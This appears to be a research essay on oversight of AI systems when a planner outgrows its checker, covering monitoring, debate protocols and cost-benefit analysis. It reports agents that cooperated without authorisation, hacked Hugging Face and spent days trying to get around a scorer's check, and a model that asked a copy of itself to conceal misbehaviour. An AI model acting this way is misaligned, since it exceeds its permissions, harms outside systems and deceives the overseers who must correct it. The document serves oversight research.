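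The unauthorised messages began in May, in ordinary training runs that clearly count as normal operation. Whether the incident itself counts is more debatable. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it occurred during routine testing, but the test was arguably extreme by design, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do and some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the behavior as unsafe.

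It is less clear that the gap in power went unnoticed. People at OpenAI saw the signs, but those who could act didn't realise they were dealing with a large group of cooperating agents. The gap counts as unnoticed by the definition used here, because nobody responsible inferred it in time.

Such a gap may be detectable, since the records from the incident contained evidence of the problem. When OpenAI later used AI monitors to review the agents' reasoning, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more frequent during one of the training runs. However, OpenAI had first used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, which it couldn't have done for a problem nobody had seen before.

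Other developers have had similar trouble. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have said their models broke into real systems during pre-release testing.

### Gaps that developers noticed

OpenAI was quicker to act on its next model. On 26 August, before it released GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it was strengthening the safeguards on its research systems, for two separate reasons: the July incident and Astra's capabilities. It planned stricter isolation and more computing power for monitoring. Axios reports that OpenAI also delayed the release while it reviewed its safety practices. OpenAI launched Astra in September, at first to a limited set of organisations.

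This is good evidence for the 2016 objector. OpenAI saw a large gain in capability coming and changed its safeguards before customers had the model. But it runs dedicated tests for hacking ability, and by August it had recently had a serious incident involving hacking. Developers may be slower to notice a gain in a skill they don't test. Customers also couldn't tell from the warning whether their own checkers would cope with Astra.

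METR noticed another change at Anthropic, with more difficulty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied the company's internal data from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

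The size of the change surprised some people who were well placed to expect it. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi also notes that a single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain the results from public models alone. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

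Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

### Whether AI designers would notice

The 2016 comment was about gaps that go unnoticed by the AI systems that design new AI systems. AI already does much of the work of developing AI. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from using AI. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants, and that research doesn't yet advance mainly through fully autonomous work. So noticing a gap is still up to people, though they increasingly have AI help.

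Working with the models every day doesn't make people good at measuring them. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

AI systems are not yet good at the judgement this job requires either. Models failed to produce a useful evaluation for METR, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The AI monitors at OpenAI were more successful, but they searched a huge number of records for a kind of behavior that people had already identified, while designing an evaluation is closer to deciding what to look for.

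The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how well models judge their own abilities and those of other systems. The agents could apparently tell where they needed help, since 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They also concluded that some of their tasks might be impossible, as the experts who wrote the tasks had suspected.

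They were much worse at judging the scorer. They had read the test's published paper and code, which described a check on how a model had found its answer, and they spent days trying to get around that check. OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't include it, so their attack didn't raise their scores. An AI designer could make the same mistake if it relied on a description of a checker without testing the checker itself.

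Hundreds of agents knew they could do more together than alone, but OpenAI learned of this gap from a security alert. Some of the agents called themselves a swarm, divided up the work and offered each other their expertise. Some also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One stopped to consider whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

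These agents were trying to pass a test, and a system trained to find and report gaps might act differently. But the incidents OpenAI shared with METR in June included attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. A developer who plans to have copies of a model watch each other should first test whether the copies report what they see.

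## Designs for large gaps and what they cost

A developer that might not notice a large capability gap in time can still prepare for one. It can arrange for the stronger system to stop when the gap grows, keep the two systems close in capability, use a check that works across enormous gaps, or try to build a stronger system that has no reason to exploit a gap.

### Stopping the stronger system

Yudkowsky's advice on Arbital is to stop or limit a subsystem that gets too far ahead. To follow it, the database company has to decide what triggers a stop, how often it can accept a wrong decision, and who acts.

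A simple trigger is a list of events, such as a new model or tool. The company can stop the planner at each one and restart it only after retesting the checker. To catch gaps that the list misses, it might also plant 100 faults in the planner's plans each month and stop the planner if the checker finds fewer than 85.

Suppose the checker normally finds 90% of such faults and the company considers 80% unsafe. A checker still working at 90% will find fewer than 85 by chance in about 4% of tests, which means one false alarm about every two years. If its true rate has fallen to 80%, it will still find 85 or more in about 13% of tests, and the company will carry on for another month with an unsafe pair. At a true rate of 70%, this happens in fewer than 1 test in 1,000. The rule therefore detects large gaps reliably and is least reliable for gaps just past the tolerance. With 400 planted faults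 and the same 85% threshold, false alarms fall below 0.1% and missed alarms below 1%, but engineers have to invent four times as many faults, all as hard to find as the planner's own.

Software should stop the planner, because people who see a warning may lack the authority or the information to act on it, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Restarting the planner requires judgement, so a named engineer should decide. This engineer should preferably work outside the team that depends on the planner, since that team loses work every day the planner is off. The planner must not have permission to change the software that stops it.

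The company can also limit the planner instead of stopping it, for example by taking away a tool, lowering its effort setting or having someone read each plan. The planner can then still do some of its work, but the company has to test whether the limits bring it back within the checker's tolerance.

Testing accounts for most of the cost. If each planted fault takes $20 of an engineer's time, monthly tests with 100 faults cost $24,000 a year. If a false alarm costs $5,000 in lost work, one every two years adds $2,500 a year.

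This design can handle a gap of any size if the gap opens slowly enough or comes with an event on the list. It fails if a gap opens and does damage between two tests, or if the planner behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Keeping the systems close

The company could use the same model as planner and checker and replace both at once, so that no upgrade could open a gap in general ability between them. The company would have to pay for a top model to do the checking, at the same effort setting as the planner, which could nearly double its bill. This design makes a large gap less likely but doesn't tolerate one, and the checker shares the planner's weaknesses.

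A model can be lenient with its own work even if no one trained it to be. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked 10 models to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. They showed each model the same action in different ways, including as its own earlier turn in a conversation and as text from a user in a new conversation. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and 0 when it appeared to have just leaked them itself.

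The researchers also measured how well the ratings separated working code from failing code. When the model rated code in a new conversation, working code got a higher rating than failing code in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the model rated code from its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. More reasoning didn't consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so where the code appears in the conversation matters more than whether the model is told it wrote it.

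The company can easily avoid much of this problem by giving the checker each plan in a new conversation. If it doesn't, its tests may not reveal the problem. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced and often disappeared for actions from elsewhere, so a model that reviews its own plans could find nearly all the planted faults and still miss the ones it made itself.

A new conversation doesn't remove a model's blind spots. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from checking as the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the percentage of all answers that are correct, so a model that gets 60% of its answers right, and 75% of the accepted ones, gains 15 points. Models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from another family checked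 them. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. One likely reason for the small gains is that newer models already check their work as they answer, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to catch. Qwen3 checked its work in 96% of its answers.

Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models give the same answers beyond what their accuracy would predict. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B to be right on 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51% and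 the small Qwen model 41%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and that errors were especially similar among models that share a developer or an architecture. If this trend has continued, buying the checker from another company now helps less than it used to.

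Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't stop AI judges from favouring their own answers either. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding authorship removed only about 8% of this bias.

Some of what looks like favouritism is confusion. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how often judges chose their own wrong answer with how often they chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. Llama-3.1-8B's apparent self-preference vanished on a reading test, while about half of Gemma-2-9B's remained on a test of general helpfulness.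 The distinction matters for understanding the models but is of little help to the company, because a checker that is confused about the same things as the planner will miss the planner's faults anyway.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) uses a model from reliability engineering to show when adding a different reviewer catches more faults than adding copies of the same one. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If two reviewers miss faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. But if copies of one AI model share blind spots that cover 3% of faults, adding more copies can't reduce the missed faults below 3%. Adding one different reviewer is therefore better than adding any number of copies whenever the shared blind spots cover more than 1% of faults. The real advantage is smaller, because some faults are hard for every AI model to catch.

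Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared same-model and mixed-model reviews using 150 errors planted in 30 files that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third developer, was no better than Opus 4.6. The study is small, and Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

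The company would probably do best with a checker that is about as capable as the planner and comes from another developer. The two models would then no longer be guaranteed to improve together, since their developers release models at different times, and the company would have to test the pair after every release.

### Checks that work across enormous gaps

#### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a limited verifier tests a claim made by a far more capable prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green holds two balls that look identical to him, and a prover claims that their colors differ. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, even a prover with unlimited ability can only guess, and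 its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The man doesn't have to be clever, but he does have to keep his coin tosses secret.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that this approach lets a verifier doing polynomial work check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. An amount of work or memory is polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n², and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

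His theorem requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem, but whether a contract is fair or a plan is sensible depends on human judgement. Theorists treat that judgement as a black box, which answers questions but which nobody can look inside. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the theorem is false once a computation can consult a black box.

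Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain why in *How to Avoid Debate*. If a conclusion depends on every one of thousands of human judgements being right, the verifier has to check them all and saves no effort. The paper does construct proofs for conclusions that hold even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. If a conclusion changes only when more than 5% of the judgements are wrong, checking 90 at random gives a 99% chance of finding an error whenever enough are wrong to change it. The full protocol also has to establish that the prover asked the right questions. Its other proofs cover black boxes with a particular algebraic structure, and a database can be converted to have that structure.

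The database company can use a simple check of this kind, a short program that compares every record before and after the move. The program will detect a missing record however capable the planner is, but it can't check whether the new access rules are sensible.

#### Doubly-efficient debate

Adding a second prover is one way to handle human judgement. In the original 2018 proposal for debate, the honest side might have had to do exponential work to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which it does not. In the simplest, prover A writes out every step of its reasoning, prover B points to a step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The provers and the judge can also question separate copies of each prover that can't communicate, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. For reasoning with T steps, the theorem gives

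honest prover's work: O(T log T)

judge's work: O(l log T)

human judgements: O(1)

Here l is the length of a question to a human, and O describes how fast a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors. If T rises from 1,000 to 1 million, the honest prover's work grows about 2,000-fold and the judge's work doubles, but the number of human judgements stays the same.

The honest prover can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, because computing power can't make a false step true. Chen and colleagues list equal ability among the assumptions of debate, but in this protocol the honest prover doesn't have to match its opponent. It must be able to follow all the steps and predict very accurately how people would judge them. A developer also has to train it to report mistakes instead of colluding.

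People don't always agree, so a second theorem covers judgements that vary. It uses a number K to limit how much errors in the probabilities of those judgements can change the probability of the conclusion. If K is 2, an error of one percentage point changes it by less than two points. Suppose A is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the judge asks human raters, and A loses if the share who find one differs too much from 75%. The honest side wins a single debate at least 60% of the time, so the majority result of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

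The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, but it can still be enormous. The published protocol has the judge collect 192 × (150K)² × log 100 answers to settle one objection, which is about 20 million even when K is 1. These constants were chosen to prove a theorem, and a practical version would use far fewer raters and accept a weaker guarantee. The number of judgements also grows with K², so the protocol no longer meaningfully reduces it once K approaches the square root of T.

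The protocols don't cover work that has no written justification a person could check. If an AI recognises a good plan by something like intuition, and the full reasoning would be impossibly long, B has no step to point to. The protocols also rely on human judgement being right, because the judge will accept a wrong step if most people would. When the protocols apply, the main drawback is that A has to justify everything in writing and B has to check it all.

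#### Prover-estimator debate

The prover in a debate doesn't have to write out its full argument if it splits its claim into subclaims and the critic chooses one to split further. A dishonest prover can exploit this. Suppose a fast test shows that a huge number is not prime, but neither side can find its factors. The prover claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. The critic can tell from the test that at least one range does, but it will probably choose a range where the claim is true.

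In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the critic estimate the probability of each subclaim instead. The prover must then say which estimate is wrong, and in which direction. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the critic can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will usually choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 points. If it uses the same trick in the next round, the error is about 1 point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the errors it finds, so it earns very little. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimates.

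The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can expect to earn when the debate has d levels of splitting:

reward of an honest prover ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

reward of any prover ≤ P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

P(correct) is how often the prover gives the right answer, and η is an error that the critic can reduce with more computation. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one if η is small enough.

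The first line requires the honest prover to be able to answer every subclaim. It also requires a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of changing, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. In the paper's example, a claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs ten subclaims to be true at once has a ρ of 10. If every argument the prover can find is too unstable, the protocol rejects the conclusion even if it is true. The second line doesn't depend on stability, so this failure makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

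The protocol can handle a huge gap between the AI systems and the human judge, but not between the prover and the critic. In the proof, the critic can run the prover's own strategy any number of times and do further computation. A developer could meet this requirement by using a copy of the prover as the critic, but a much less capable critic would not qualify.

The critic's computing grows in proportion to

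q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the problem. Going from two subclaims to ten raises 2^(3q) from 64 to about a billion. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, so η has to be smaller than that, which makes 1/η² more than 16 million. These figures come from an upper bound, and the real cost may be much lower. But the authors expect a saving over checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, and q can't be very large.

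The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected the mistake, and the current version dates from July 2026. A developer who relies on such a guarantee also relies on people having checked the proof.

### Removing the motive

A gap is less dangerous if the stronger system isn't trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky wants designers to start by making sure it has no motive to, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a capable AI. Developers can at least avoid creating the motive themselves. If the database company trains its planner further, it can keep the checker's verdicts out of the training, so that the planner is never rewarded for getting a fault accepted. The company would then have to pay for another source of feedback, and the planner might improve more slowly.

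If this worked completely, the planner would not deliberately exploit a gap of any size. But it would still make mistakes, and a very capable planner could make some that the checker can't find. A checker can also fail without a motive. Khullar and colleagues' monitors were lenient with their own actions, though they were probably not plotting anything.

To test whether the planner's faults are deliberate, the company could tell it that an expert will examine every plan, then tell it that the checker is switched off, and compare how many faults it produces. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both cases. If 2% of plans contain faults in the first case and 4% in the second, a test with 1,000 plans in each would detect the difference about three times in four. A difference could also mean that the planner takes less care when it believes its plans won't be checked, which the company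 would want to know anyway.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the planner may have recognised the test. The evidence would be stronger if the planner also ignored a chance to tamper with the checker, such as a password for the checker's settings left in a file. The company could search the training records for signs that the planner had ever benefited from deceiving a checker, and researchers could examine the planner's internal workings for signs that it was looking for ways past the check. If none of these revealed a problem, the company would have fairly good reason to trust this planner.

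The company would have less reason to trust the next planner. A more capable planner may notice openings that the old one missed, or realise that it could get away with something the old one thought it couldn't. If a planner had no motive to exploit these opportunities, the company would be protected however large the gap, but the evidence that it has no motive covers only the opportunities that the tested planner could recognise. The company therefore has to repeat these tests after an upgrade, just as it does for a tolerance.

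### When a design is worth its cost

Let q now stand for the chance that an unnoticed gap beyond tolerance arises during a system's lifetime. Let f be the chance that such a gap causes a failure, r the share of those failures that a design prevents, L the loss from a failure, and C the cost of the design. The design pays for itself if

q × f × r × L > C

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose f is 20% and r is 50%. The design is then worth up to a thousandth of L if q is 1%, and up to a hundred-thousandth of L if q is 0.01%.

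| Loss from a failure | Value of the design if q = 1% | Value if q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $1 million |

For a company that could lose $100 million, a design that costs $20,000 breaks even when q is 0.2%. It is well worth the money at the higher value of q, but a waste at the lower one. For other designs, the decision is the same across this range. Giving the checker a new conversation for each plan is worth doing because it costs almost nothing. Collecting 20 million human judgements would cost far more than $100,000, which is too much at either value of q.

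Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that q is 1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.01%. The average is about 0.11%, which makes the design worth about $10,900, so the company shouldn't buy it. But if it could find out which value is right, it would have a 10% chance of discovering that the design is worth $80,000 more than it costs. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $8,000 to find out, perhaps by measuring how often past upgrades opened gaps that nobody noticed.

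The formula also leaves out any harm the design causes. At the lower value of q, the design prevents a failure in 1 in 100,000 systems. If an automatic stop has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing an equally bad failure, for example by interrupting the move halfway, the company is better off without it.

If a failure could kill everyone, L is so large that q hardly seems to matter. If we put L at $1,000 trillion, the design is worth $10 billion even when q is 0.01%, and $100,000 when q is one in a billion. But the same reasoning justifies almost any safety measure with some chance of working, and no developer has the money or the researchers for all of them.

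Regulators sometimes set a limit on risk instead. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. If q were a yearly chance of 1%, the yearly chance of a failure would be 1 in 500, which is 20 times that limit, and the design would only halve that chance. If q were 0.01%, the chance would be a fifth of the limit without any special design. A developer can use a limit like this to decide when it has done enough, but not to decide which measure to pay for first.

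To decide that, the developer has to compare the design with other safety work that would take the same money and people. Suppose the same budget could pay for better protection against theft of the model, which would lower the chance of an equally large loss by 1 in 10,000. L is the same on both sides, so it cancels out, and the choice depends on q again. The gap design lowers the chance of a loss ten times as much as the theft protection if q is 1%, equally if q is 0.1%, and a tenth as much if q is 0.01%.

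A design does better in this comparison if it also prevents failures unrelated to large gaps. A checker from a different developer can find ordinary mistakes that a copy of the planner would miss, and monthly tests with planted faults can reveal a badly set up checker. The company gets these benefits even if q is zero. Prover-estimator debate could also improve everyday training, but its extra computing is harder to justify if the developer expects the judge to keep up without it.
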